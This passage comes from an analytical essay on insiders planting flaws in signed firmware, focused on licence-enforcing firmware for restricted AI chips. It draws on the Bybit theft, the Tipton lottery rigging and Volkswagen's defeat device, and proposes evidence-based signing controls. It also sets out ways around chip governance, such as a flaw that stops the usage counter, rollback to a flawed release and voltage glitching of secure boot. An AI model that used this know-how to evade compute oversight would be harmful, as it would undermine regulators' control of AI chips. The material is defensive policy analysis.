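The last row shows that people at the signing step could in principle make a large difference. In the firmware workflow that Cooper and colleagues describe, one or more approvers examine the code according to the company's policy before submitting it for signing. If that policy required them to read every source change, they would in effect be two more code reviewers, with the same weaknesses as the others and much more to read, since one update can combine hundreds of changes. Dual control does not require this, and a company could fully satisfy it with two people who only compare hashes.

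Giving the signers links to the review, build and test records helps less than it might appear, because they all see the same evidence. A second signer can notice something the first one missed, but not something the records leave out. Suppose the records contain a sign of the flaw 5% of the time, and each signer who looks has an independent 90% chance of noticing it. One signer then catches 4.5% of flaws, two catch 4.95%, and no number of signers can catch more than 5%.

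When tampering happens during the build, as in the SolarWinds attack, reviewers never see the altered code, so *r* = 0. An independent rebuild might raise *b* to 0.9 or more, reducing the chance of signing the flaw from 100% to 10% or less. Signers who see only the hash still don't reduce that chance, because the release system computed the hash from the altered file.

NIST does not present the signing session as a defence against bad source code. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), which summarises NIST's guidance, begins its recommendations with secure development, review and approval. The paper it summarises lists an insider attack among the ways malicious code can get signed, and advises companies to vet code before signing it.

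### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although moving the money required approval from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. The thieves, whom investigators identified as a North Korean state-sponsored group, did not need to steal the signers' keys.

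Bybit managed the wallet through Safe{Wallet}, a web application from another company. When one authorised person proposed a transfer, the application showed it to the others and collected their signatures. The attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to alter the application's code. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* dates the change to 19 February, two days before the theft. The altered code activated only for transactions from particular addresses, including Bybit's, so the application behaved normally for almost everyone else.

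Each signer could look at the web page and the signing device, which held the signer's key. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the device received a different request that would give the attackers control of the wallet. Rivas and colleagues had to infer part of this from the altered code, but BlockSec's later *Bybit Incident* (2026) also describes a legitimate transaction on the page and a different one sent to the devices.

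A careful signer might have noticed the difference. Depending on the model, the device either showed the request as a set of fields or asked for approval without showing its contents in readable form. Even the better displays showed long strings of characters that few people could interpret. The most important warning was a field set to 1, where an ordinary transfer would have 0. Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same value in January, so even a signer who spotted it could have thought it harmless. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted what the web page showed them.

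The theft resembles a bad firmware release. Several authorised people used genuine keys to approve something they could not read, relying on a description from one source. If five approvals had been required, five people would have seen the same false description.

In other respects, the comparison makes dual control look more effective than it is. Bybit's signers could have found a mismatch between the page and the device. The equivalent in a chip company would be an intruder who swaps the firmware file while the signing screen still shows the expected version. Signers could catch that by obtaining the official file separately and computing its hash themselves. If the flaw is in the approved source, comparing one screen with another won't reveal it, because the hash belongs to the official file, the version number is right and the reviewers did approve the changes.

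A payment is also far easier to check than a program. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that checked each transaction against fixed policies might have prevented the theft. Such a service could refuse any request except a transfer to an approved address. No comparably short rule can distinguish firmware with a planted flaw from firmware without one.

The consequences also differ. Bybit's loss was obvious almost immediately but hard to reverse. A chipmaker can replace bad firmware once it learns the firmware is bad, but a false location report involves no missing funds that would alert the company.

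### What a test certificate covers

Signers could ask for a test report or an outside laboratory's certificate. Unlike a hash, either document would give some information about how the program behaves. Its value depends on which file the laboratory examined and under what conditions.

Gambling regulators have relied on such certificates for years, because a player cannot tell whether a computer is drawing numbers fairly. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario's *Software Random Number Generator* requires the numbers to pass statistical tests. For instance, a frequency test checks whether each number comes up about as often as it should, and a serial correlation test checks whether one number is related to the next. In a *Certificate of Integrity* for an online gambling company's generator, the testing laboratory GLI based its approval on statistical tests and an inspection of the source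 code. GLI also stated that its findings covered only the software and hardware it had examined.

That limitation mattered in the case of Eddie Tipton, who rigged American lotteries while he was information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association. The association supplied equipment and services to dozens of lotteries. The magazine Artful Living reports that Tipton wrote software for its random number generators, handled its network security and reviewed the security of lottery games in nearly three dozen states. Investigators linked him to rigged jackpots between 2005 and 2011, according to Fox Business' *Memo*.

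ITPro's *US lottery security head 'fixed results'* reports that the computer that drew the numbers in Iowa was kept in a glass room under constant camera surveillance, where two people had to be present. Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery* recounts that Tipton had put malicious code into the number generator's own software. At his trial in 2015, the prosecutor had wrongly suggested that he inserted a drive containing malicious software while colleagues were in the room. The people in the room could watch what he did to the machine but could not see what the program would do.

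*Criminal Complaint* (Freymiller, 2016) describes what an analyst found on three old machines that the Wisconsin lottery had kept in storage. One file interfered with a draw only if it took place after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. The program then replaced its random starting value with one computed from facts that Tipton knew. At all other times it drew numbers normally.

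The analyst checked Wisconsin's past draws and found four that met the conditions, the first on 29 December 2007 and the last on 29 December 2010. The lottery held two draws a week, or 314 in that period, and the code did not affect the other 310. When he recreated the conditions of the four draws on the original machines, he got the same winning numbers.

The evidence from Wisconsin suggests that the file that drew the numbers was not the one outside experts had approved, although people sometimes say that a laboratory certified the malicious code. The association normally submitted its software for outside verification, and the analyst found that the malicious file was not the one it had submitted. According to an investigator's affidavit described in the ABA Journal, the code went onto the machine after a security firm had audited it. Tipton's accomplice Robert Rhodes said Tipton had boasted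 of compiling the program on camera while an outside auditor monitored him online, and of slipping in his own file with the same size and checksum as the legitimate one.

If the test report includes the SHA-384 hash of the tested file, each signer can check for this kind of substitution by comparing that hash with the one awaiting signature, and refuse to sign if they differ. Some checksums, which are short values computed from a file, detect only accidental changes, so someone can make two different files match. This is not feasible in practice with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-384.

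### Why tests miss rare conditions

Matching the hashes would not have helped if Tipton's malicious file had been the one sent to the laboratory. A laboratory working office hours would never have triggered the code, which activated only after 8 p.m. On an ordinary day, the laboratory could have drawn millions of numbers and correctly found them random.

If a fraction *q* of all tests would activate the hidden logic and the tester chooses *n* tests at random, the chance that none of them activates it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that several reviewers all miss a flaw.

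In Wisconsin, 4 of the 314 draws at the usual hour were affected. Someone who re-examined ten of those draws at random would have had an 88% chance of missing all four. If a flaw is triggered by a condition that arises once in a billion tests, a million tests would miss it 99.9% of the time. Whoever plants the flaw can choose a rarer condition, and the tester then has to run more tests to have the same chance of finding it.

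A test can also activate the logic and still miss it if nobody can recognise the result. A rigged lottery draw, for example, produced six ordinary-looking numbers. Statistical tests measure whether numbers are evenly spread and unrelated to each other, so a sequence that somebody can predict may still pass.

Tipton's preparations show how easy the right test would have been. Before a rigged draw, he set a test computer to the date and time of the draw and ran the program repeatedly, writing down the results. According to Forgrave, this reduced the possible winning combinations for one Iowa draw from 10,939,383 to a few hundred. Suppose there were 300, all equally likely. A tester who knew only which evening to try could have set the clock to it and run 50 draws, with about a 99% chance of seeing some combination twice. With an honest generator, the chance would have been about one in 9,000.

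Reading the source would have been a better way to find the malicious code. Wisconsin's forensic expert summarised part of it in only 21 lines of plain language, and Tipton had not concealed it within the program. A laboratory that inspects source code, as GLI did for its certificate, might well have noticed a list of special dates in a program for drawing random numbers. The certificate's value would then come from code review, and the signers would be relying on one more reviewer whose work they could not see.

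Testing did not expose Tipton. In 2011 a lawyer tried to claim a $16.5 million Iowa prize for a client who insisted on anonymity. Investigators became suspicious, and in October 2014 they released a petrol station's video of someone buying the ticket. Several people who had worked with Tipton recognised his voice. The analysis of Wisconsin's machines came only after his conviction, more than ten years after the first rigged draw.

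### Software that recognises the test

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests with software that detected when a car was being tested and turned the full pollution controls on only then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015, the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced the EPA's original notice, which covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015.

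In this case, the cars tested in the laboratory ran the same software as customers' cars, so comparing hashes would not have revealed anything. The certificate accurately described how the cars behaved in the test, and regulators assumed that they behaved the same way elsewhere.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised doubts in 2014 after measuring cars' emissions on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the agencies demanded an explanation and that Volkswagen eventually admitted the cars had a second calibration, meant to run only during certification testing.

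Road tests exposed Volkswagen's software because it lowered emissions only when it detected a test. Almost any drive outside a laboratory would have shown the excess emissions to someone with the right instruments. Tipton's program rigged only about one draw in 80, so an unannounced test on a random evening would probably have found nothing wrong.

*EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), from the convenience store trade association NACS, reported that within days of the notice the EPA told manufacturers it would add evaluations to look for such software. A chipmaker could do something similar by having a separate team test its firmware in an ordinary data centre, under conditions the firmware's developers cannot predict. This would be a good way to find a location check that works properly only on the test bench, but a poor way to find a licence check that fails for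 one unusual date.

The Volkswagen case also shows that the signers' employer matters. Volkswagen disclosed nothing about the second calibration until regulators pressed it, so two of its employees at a signing session would have been approving what the company intended to sell.

### Reasons to keep the second signer

Dual control still prevents the easiest attack, in which one insider signs a malicious file alone. That attack would take only one session with the key and no understanding of the firmware. Planting a flaw in the source takes more skill and time, because the insider has to write a subtle one, get it past a reviewer and wait for the next release. It also leaves a permanent record under the author's account that the company can examine later. Dual control cannot detect planted flaws, but a company that dropped its second signer for that reason would make the easier attack possible.

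The other argument for dual control is that the company could improve it by requiring stronger evidence at the signing step, such as a matching hash from an independent rebuild. That step is a natural place for the requirement because every official release has to pass through it, however many teams and suppliers contributed. NIST's workflow already allows for this, since the signing system inspects the file, the approvals and the accompanying data before it signs anything. If the system enforced the requirement, an insider would also find it harder to get around by persuading a tired colleague.

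Giving two people the authority to refuse a release helps only if they sometimes have a reason to use it. If a release is due that evening and a large customer is waiting for the fix, a signer who has seen only a matching 96-character hexadecimal hash will almost certainly approve. A failed rebuild, or a test report for a different file, would let the signer hold up the release and explain why.

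## Why a planted flaw lasts in firmware that restricts AI chips

A company that signs firmware with a planted flaw may discover the flaw months later and publish a corrected version. With most software, the correction removes much of the danger because users want it. But the owner of a chip whose firmware restricts its use may prefer the flawed version. How long the flaw stays useful depends on how the restriction works. Offline Licensing is a good test case because its design is public.

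### How Offline Licensing works

Two reports proposed the idea in January 2024. Later that year Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out a minimal version that a chipmaker could send to existing chips as a firmware update. A regulator issues each licence as a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number, and signs it with the regulator's own private key. The chip then goes through these steps:

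1. At start-up, secure boot checks the chipmaker's signature on the firmware, and rollback protection checks that the version is not too old.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It accepts one only if the regulator's signature is valid, the device identity matches, the allowance is reasonable and the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. If it finds no such licence, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
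4. If it finds one, it records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot easily change, and adds the allowance to a usage counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip's clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip needs no network connection, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features, but did not show how much protected memory it had to spare.

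Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 × 10⁹ cycles a second, it lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or about 6.8 days. A chip in constant use for five years would need 268 such licences. That could be a problem, because Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits in the one-way fuses that would record used licences. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would run out in less than two years. The regulator could issue longer licences, but a decision to stop issuing them would then take longer to have any effect.

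Every step after the first happens in firmware, including the check of the regulator's signature, so an insider who can alter the firmware can alter any of them. If a planted flaw stopped the counter from falling, the chip would still reject forged licences and licences for other chips, and would look normal in most tests, but a single 6.8-day licence would last as long as the chip stayed on. In Petrie's minimal design, the remaining allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so the owner would need another licence after each restart. With a restart every three months, the owner would need 20 licences over the five years instead of 268.

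In a passage about stolen keys, Petrie says that somebody could get a chipmaker's employee to introduce a backdoor or create a modified version of the firmware. Petrie advises keeping the chipmaker's signing key secure, but that does not help if the backdoor is added before signing. Petrie also recommends, for more general reasons, that auditors and researchers with no ties to chipmakers examine the design and try to break it.

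### What has followed the 2024 design

Firmware-based offline licensing appears more in proposals than in products. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found it in three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use it to let governments pause large training runs on chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers firmware licences on current chips very unlikely to hold against a state, though security cameras around the chips might help.

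Intel already restricts chips commercially through Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain functions (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). Governments have no comparable tool for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates usage meters and off-switches built into the chip as still needing research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years.

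### The owner's reasons to keep the flaw

The xz backdoor targeted xz's users, so they wanted it removed. A flaw that stops a licence counter harms the regulator but lets the chip's owner use the chip freely. O'Gara and colleagues say this threat model differs from that of most chip security because the users themselves could be the attackers. An owner who notices the flaw can keep quiet and decline an update that would fix it.

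Nvidia has had a milder version of this problem. In 2021 it limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally published a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep it. The stakes were lower because the limit protected only Nvidia's plans for who should buy which card.

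Rollback protection is meant to block unwanted old firmware versions by only letting the chip's minimum version go up. Suppose version 12 is sound, version 13 contains the planted flaw, and version 14 corrects it.

| State of the chip after version 14 comes out | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| Runs 13, and the owner declines the update | Go on running 13 |
| Runs 14, but the minimum is still 12 | Go back to 13 |
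| Runs 12 and never had 13 | Install 13 from somebody else's copy |
| Runs 14, and the minimum is now 14 | Nothing, since the chip rejects 13 |

The chipmaker's signature on version 13 remains valid, so a copy of the file works on every chip of that model whose minimum version is 13 or lower. Removing the file from the company's website therefore achieves little. To block it, the company has to raise the minimum on every chip. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single vulnerable release indefinitely on chips whose minimum has not moved past it. An insider therefore needs to get a flaw into only one signed release.

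### Recovering from a bad release

The company can set the higher minimum on new chips at the factory. For chips it has already sold, it depends on the owner to install version 14 and raise the minimum. Petrie suggests rewarding owners who do this, for instance by making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would matter much to someone who bought the chips on the black market.

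Attestation can show the regulator which owners have complied, especially if, as Petrie suggests, the signed report also gives the chip's minimum version. The regulator could then refuse new licences to any chip that had not moved to version 14. A chip with a working counter and four saved licences would stop within 34 days, even if its owner stopped responding. Licences have an advantage over ordinary updates here, because the regulator does not have to find the chip or send it a command.

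Whether it works depends on which part of the firmware contains the flaw.

| Part with the planted flaw | What happens if the owner keeps version 13 |
|---|---|
| Location check | The chip stops when its licences run out |
| Usage counter | The chip runs until it loses power, then needs one more licence |
| Licence check | The chip accepts an invalid licence and keeps running |
| Attestation report | The regulator may renew the licences, because the report names version 14 |

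So refusing licences works well against a flaw in some other rule but poorly against a flaw in the licensing itself. A regulator might notice that a chip had stopped requesting licences, but the chip could equally be broken or in storage. A careful owner could also keep requesting licences as usual, and the flaw would then show no outward sign until the regulator refused a licence and the chip kept running.

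Designers can make the attestation report harder to falsify by having a small, separate piece of code inspect the main firmware before it runs and sign the result. An insider who could alter only the main firmware could not then hide which version is running. Attestation would still not reveal an undiscovered flaw.

A stricter approach is to make updates compulsory. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a separate "guarantee processor" to AI chips that checks what the chip is doing and can enforce rules. It could block the chip unless the owner installed firmware updates regularly, for example every three months. An owner could then keep a flawed release for three months at most, unless the flaw was in the code that enforced the deadline. But compulsory updates also give a dishonest employee about 20 chances in five years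 to send new code to every chip, including chips whose owners would rather have kept sound firmware.

The licence check could also move out of firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with thousands of small circuits. Each circuit verifies licences itself and controls some essential operation, such as routing data. The regulator's public key is built into the circuit. Firmware would only carry messages to and from these circuits, so changing it could not produce a valid licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 circuits would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100.

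An insider on the hardware team could still plant a flaw, and circuits with the same design would all share it. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip, auditing the final layout and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Mistakes in hardware would also be much harder to correct. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that manufacturers typically cannot fix flaws in hardware, or in firmware stored in read-only memory, after production. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Firmware is easier for an insider to subvert but far cheaper to repair, at least when the owner cooperates.

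If the owner does not cooperate, someone may have to go to where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could, as a last resort, cut the power to an entire facility, which would work regardless of what the firmware did. The inspectors would first need to know where the facility was. The research group Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

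### Flaws that help the owner and flaws that harm the owner

Planted flaws can also work against the owner, by letting somebody secretly monitor a chip or shut it down. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists among its design goals having no backdoors for secret surveillance or control (goal 11) and no intentional security flaws that would let insiders get around the guarantees (goal 12). A separate goal is that third parties should be able to verify that the system works as expected.

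The two kinds of flaw differ most in what happens after discovery. An owner who learns of a secret shutdown command has every reason to publicise it and install the fix, much as xz's users did, so this kind of flaw should be shorter-lived once found. Finding it may still take years if the owner can't read the firmware. The regulator, rather than the owner, wants to find an escape flaw, but usually has neither the chip nor the logs.

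An owner who may refuse updates is safer from malicious ones but can also keep a flaw that weakens the restrictions. Compulsory updates prevent the owner from keeping the flaw, but whoever approves them could stop the chips by withholding the next one. The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) papers address this tradeoff partly by proposing that several parties share control over updates. Petrie's off-switch design has a similar risk, because the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places.

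Keeping the firmware secret offers little protection. Petrie and Aarne discuss a design in which tampering destroys a key that the chip needs to decrypt its firmware. They point out that a well-equipped attacker would need to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock all its chips, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20, a chip the company was selling in China, and to submit supporting documents (Export Compliance Daily, *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips*, 2025). The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that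 would let anyone access or control them remotely (AP report in Fortune, 2025).

NVIDIA went further in its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises the reasoning. Users can turn off optional software such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, and developers can patch its vulnerabilities, but nobody can do either with a backdoor built into the hardware. This is a good argument about features that owners want, but it applies less well to a licence limit, which would be pointless if the owner could turn it off, and which the owner may not want patched.

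China also can't easily check Nvidia's denial of a backdoor, for the same reasons that an insider's flaw is hard to find. A company can sincerely deny a backdoor that an employee has secretly planted. Publishing the source code and letting outsiders rebuild the firmware would be stronger evidence than a denial.

Some trade has resumed since. In August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries of the more powerful H200, to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's allowance, which James understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China, and Chinese-made chips had by then taken over much of the market. In November Nvidia decided to make foreign neoclouds run its tracking software. Customers will know about the software, so the decision doesn't contradict the denial, but it may make Chinese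 buyers more suspicious.

Suspicion has also arisen in the United States, where Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 during a board investigation. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that his resignation followed claims that he had been romantically involved with a woman whom China's Ministry of State Security had recruited as a spy. The claims are unproven and, as reported, don't involve firmware. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes how they added to a debate over whether the United States does enough to keep advanced chips out of China.

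### When a country distrusts the chip's designer

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, and both used chips from an American company. China would worry that the firmware might contain a way to spy on Chinese data centres or shut them down, or a way for American data centres to exceed the limit undetected. The company's own code review, build checks and signing procedure would do little to reassure China, because the company could be following its government's instructions.

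Baker and colleagues treat untrusted designers and manufacturers as one of several severe problems for any agreement that relies on security features inside AI chips. They think extensive disclosure of the design, combined with physical checks of the hardware, might solve this problem. But they find that most makers of high-performance chips neglect important security practices, such as inviting leading outside experts to attack their products.

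A small guarantee processor would be easier to trust than a whole AI chip, because its maker could publish the design without giving away much of commercial value. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. This should catch a processor that departs from the design, but not a flaw in the design itself. They also suggest running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide, so that one compromised processor could not approve a forbidden training run by itself. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that using more suppliers may increase the risk that one of them sabotages the chip.

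Baker and colleagues describe a way to license chips without giving one country the power to shut down another's. The country being checked would approve its own licences, using a small set of chips known to the other side. The other side would watch all communication with those chips, so it would know how many licences existed but could not refuse one. This would ease the fear of a foreign off-switch, but it would not reveal a flaw that let a chip run without a licence.

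Another proposal is to monitor AI chips from outside, with devices that record network traffic or electricity use. Both sides could examine these devices, which can be far simpler than an AI chip, and a flaw planted in the chip's firmware would not control what they recorded. For example, a power meter would still record the electricity drawn by a chip with a broken counter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) goes further, with a design that needs no processor trusted by both sides. The design copies the light in a data centre's fibre-optic cables with passive splitters, and uses coin-flip protocols where it needs random numbers. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

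External monitoring is less precise, since inspectors have to infer the computation from its traces. Baker and colleagues say parts of it remain unsolved, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such methods can cover every case. Still, rivals may find a rough measurement they both believe more useful than an exact one from firmware that only one side wrote.

### Cheaper ways to evade the rules

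Recruiting an engineer at a chipmaker is slow and risky, and someone who wants restricted computing power has other ways to get it. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a large trade in smuggled chips for China. In November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million. The buyer pays a lot but gets chips that work on arrival, because their firmware doesn't require a licence.

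Chinese companies have also rented chips in countries where the United States allowed their sale. A customer who rents a properly licensed chip does not need a flaw in its firmware. Wright (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* that the Commerce Department announced rules on 16 November to close this rental loophole.

Physical attacks would become more attractive if chips enforced licences. Briefly disturbing the voltage during start-up can make some chips accept unsigned firmware, and Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on secure boot. An attacker might also extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by small differences in their hardware rather than by a key. Their method identified chips with up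 to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

A physical attack has to be repeated on every chip, while a planted flaw works on all of them. If a physical attack costs *c* dollars per chip and an insider costs *F* dollars in total, the insider is cheaper above *F*/*c* chips. For illustration, at $1,000 per chip and $20 million for the insider, the threshold is 20,000 chips. A criminal with a few hundred stolen chips would choose the physical attack. A government that wanted to train the most advanced models might choose the insider, particularly if it already had an intelligence service that recruits people.

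Ordinary bugs are probably the strongest alternative to a planted flaw, because an attacker can look for them without recruiting anybody. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security component with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and AMD. But an insider can provide a flaw in the right place, on a known date, that few other people are likely to find, and a bug hunter cannot promise all of that.

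Insider subversion of firmware is a minor route around today's export controls, as sceptics argue, because most restricted chips have no licence check to subvert. That would change if governments came to rely on such a check. Smuggled chips would be of little use without a way to bypass it, and people who now pay $2.8 million for a rack would pay for a bypass instead. An accidental bug in the check would then last as long as a planted one, because the chips' owner would have the same reasons to keep quiet about it and refuse the update that would fix it.

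## Controls that tie the signature to reviewed source

The owner of a restricted chip may keep a flawed release for years, so the best time to stop it is before anyone signs it. Under dual control alone, the signing key works whenever two authorised people approve a request. A stricter rule would make the key work only when the request includes evidence about the source code and the build. A machine would check that evidence every time, even if the release was behind schedule.

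### An evidence-based signing rule

Let *h* be the hash of the finished firmware and *R* the exact source revision. The signing system signs *h* only if

Reviewed(*R*) and Built(*R*, *h*) and Rebuilt₁(*R*, *h*) and Rebuilt₂(*R*, *h*).

Each condition is a signed statement from a different system. For the location-check update, the process would go like this:

1. An engineer proposes the change and a colleague approves its final form. The version-control system signs a statement naming the revision, the author, the reviewer and the rules in force at the time.
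2. An isolated build platform fetches *R*, builds the firmware and signs provenance that names *R*, the build settings and *h*.
3. Two other teams, each with its own machines and administrators, build *R* again, and each signs a statement of the hash it obtained. One team could be an outside auditor working at the chipmaker's premises.
4. The signing system checks the four signatures against a list of systems it trusts, and confirms that the statements name the same revision and hash. It also checks that every change since the last release had a review, because *R* contains all of them.
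5. If anything is missing or does not match, the system refuses. Otherwise the two signers approve the request and the hardware security module signs *h*.

If an ordinary server checks the evidence in step 4 and then sends the module a signing request, whoever administers the server can skip the check. Some modules can run custom code, so the company could put the check inside the module. The list of trusted systems also needs protection, because an insider who added a fake build platform to it could supply false provenance.

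How many dishonest insiders an attack needs depends on the route. The figures below assume that the company keeps its two signers and that the new rule requires a second administrator to approve any change an administrator makes to the settings.

| Route | With two signers only | With the evidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Merge source code that nobody reviewed | 1 author, if the repository allows it | 2: the author and a reviewer |
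| Suspend the review requirement and merge a change | 1 administrator | 2 administrators |
| Alter the file during the build | 1 build engineer | 3: the build engineer and a member of each rebuild team |
| Sign a file that never went through the build | 2 signers | 4: the signers and 2 administrators of the signing system |
| Hide a flaw in source code that an honest reviewer approves | 1 author | 1 author |

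An insider will take the easiest route, and the last route still needs only one person. They must write a flaw good enough to fool a colleague, which is harder than editing a build script, but once the colleague approves it, the change meets every later condition. The figure of three for the build assumes that the teams do not share a corrupt compiler. An engineer who supplies the compiler to all of them can act alone.

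### What SLSA Source Level 4 adds

SLSA's Source Track already describes how to produce evidence of review, in four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a permanent history with signed records of how each revision came about, and level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. Level 4 adds two-party review. The author and one reviewer are enough if the organisation trusts both, but if the author is an outsider, two trusted people have to review the change.

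Level 4 ties each approval to a particular repository and branch (a line of development within the repository). An insider therefore cannot get a change approved in a loosely supervised copy of the project and then use that approval in the real one.

The standard also covers an administrator who switches off the review requirement, merges a change and switches the requirement back on. Any revision added during the gap breaks the record of continuous enforcement, and the organisation must start a new one. A signing system that required an unbroken record since the last release would reject the file. This works only if the record is accurate, and the people who run the version-control platform may have access to the keys that sign it. SLSA suggests asking roughly how many people have such access and whether two-person approvals or audit logs constrain them.

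Exceptions to the review requirement are another weakness. SLSA gives the example of a project that exempts documentation from review and recognises it by the file ending ".md". An attacker could submit a malicious program called help.md without approval. Level 4 also lets an organisation exempt a trusted robot, such as a tool that updates libraries. An engineer who controls a robot account could use it to propose a change, then approve the change themselves. SLSA's list of threats recommends two-person review even for changes that robots write. A chipmaker should follow that stricter advice for governance firmware, especially if its engineers direct AI agents that write code.

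Under expert code review, an optional SLSA control, each part of the source has a named group of experts who must approve every change to it. A chipmaker could assign the licence check to the few engineers who know it best.

The specification warns that "attestations don't do anything unless somebody inspects them", which is the reason to make the signing key depend on them.

### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

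Google has used this kind of rule for its own software for years. Borg, its internal system for running programs, launches more than 4 billion containers (programs packaged with what they need to run) a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). People could not approve each one, so a computer checks them.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the check. The team responsible for a service writes a policy, and changes to it need review like any other code change. By default, the program must have provenance tracing it to readable source, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified place in the repository, which generally implies that somebody reviewed it. Launch settings must go through the same process, so an engineer cannot switch on a debugging option at the last moment.

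Even when an employee has permission to launch a program on Borg, Borg checks the policy before it issues the cryptographic credentials that the program needs to reach other services and their data. A chipmaker's signing module could likewise check a policy before it signs firmware, even when the request comes from an authorised signer.

Google's system does not fully fit firmware. Its four standard steps do not include an independent rebuild, so they rely heavily on the build platform. Google also acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls over outside developers' changes to the third-party code it imports. A chipmaker that copied the system would still need independent rebuilds and a policy for code from its suppliers.

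The biggest difference is in emergencies, when Google lets a developer bypass the check to restore a failed service, even with unreviewed code. The developer has to give a reason, and the system logs a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the service's owners. Another process checks running programs against their policies at least once a day. Google can accept this risk because it owns the machines and can stop a bad program, whereas a chipmaker cannot recall a signature. A chipmaker might let an urgent fix go out after one rebuild instead of two, but an override that skipped review would give an insider a file that chips accept until somebody raises their minimum version.

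Lees and Chuvakin write that Google at first recorded violations without blocking them, and that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically enforce the rules almost immediately. Applying the rules across teams with different tools was "a huge challenge", and they recommend giving a central team control of the route to production. A chipmaker whose memory, networking and security firmware come from separate groups should expect similar difficulty.

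### Outside auditors who read the firmware

All this evidence comes from the company, so it cannot reassure an outsider who suspects the company, but an outside audit can help. The Open Compute Project is a non-profit through which data-centre operators and their suppliers develop shared designs and standards. Its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., sets out a common procedure for auditing data-centre devices.

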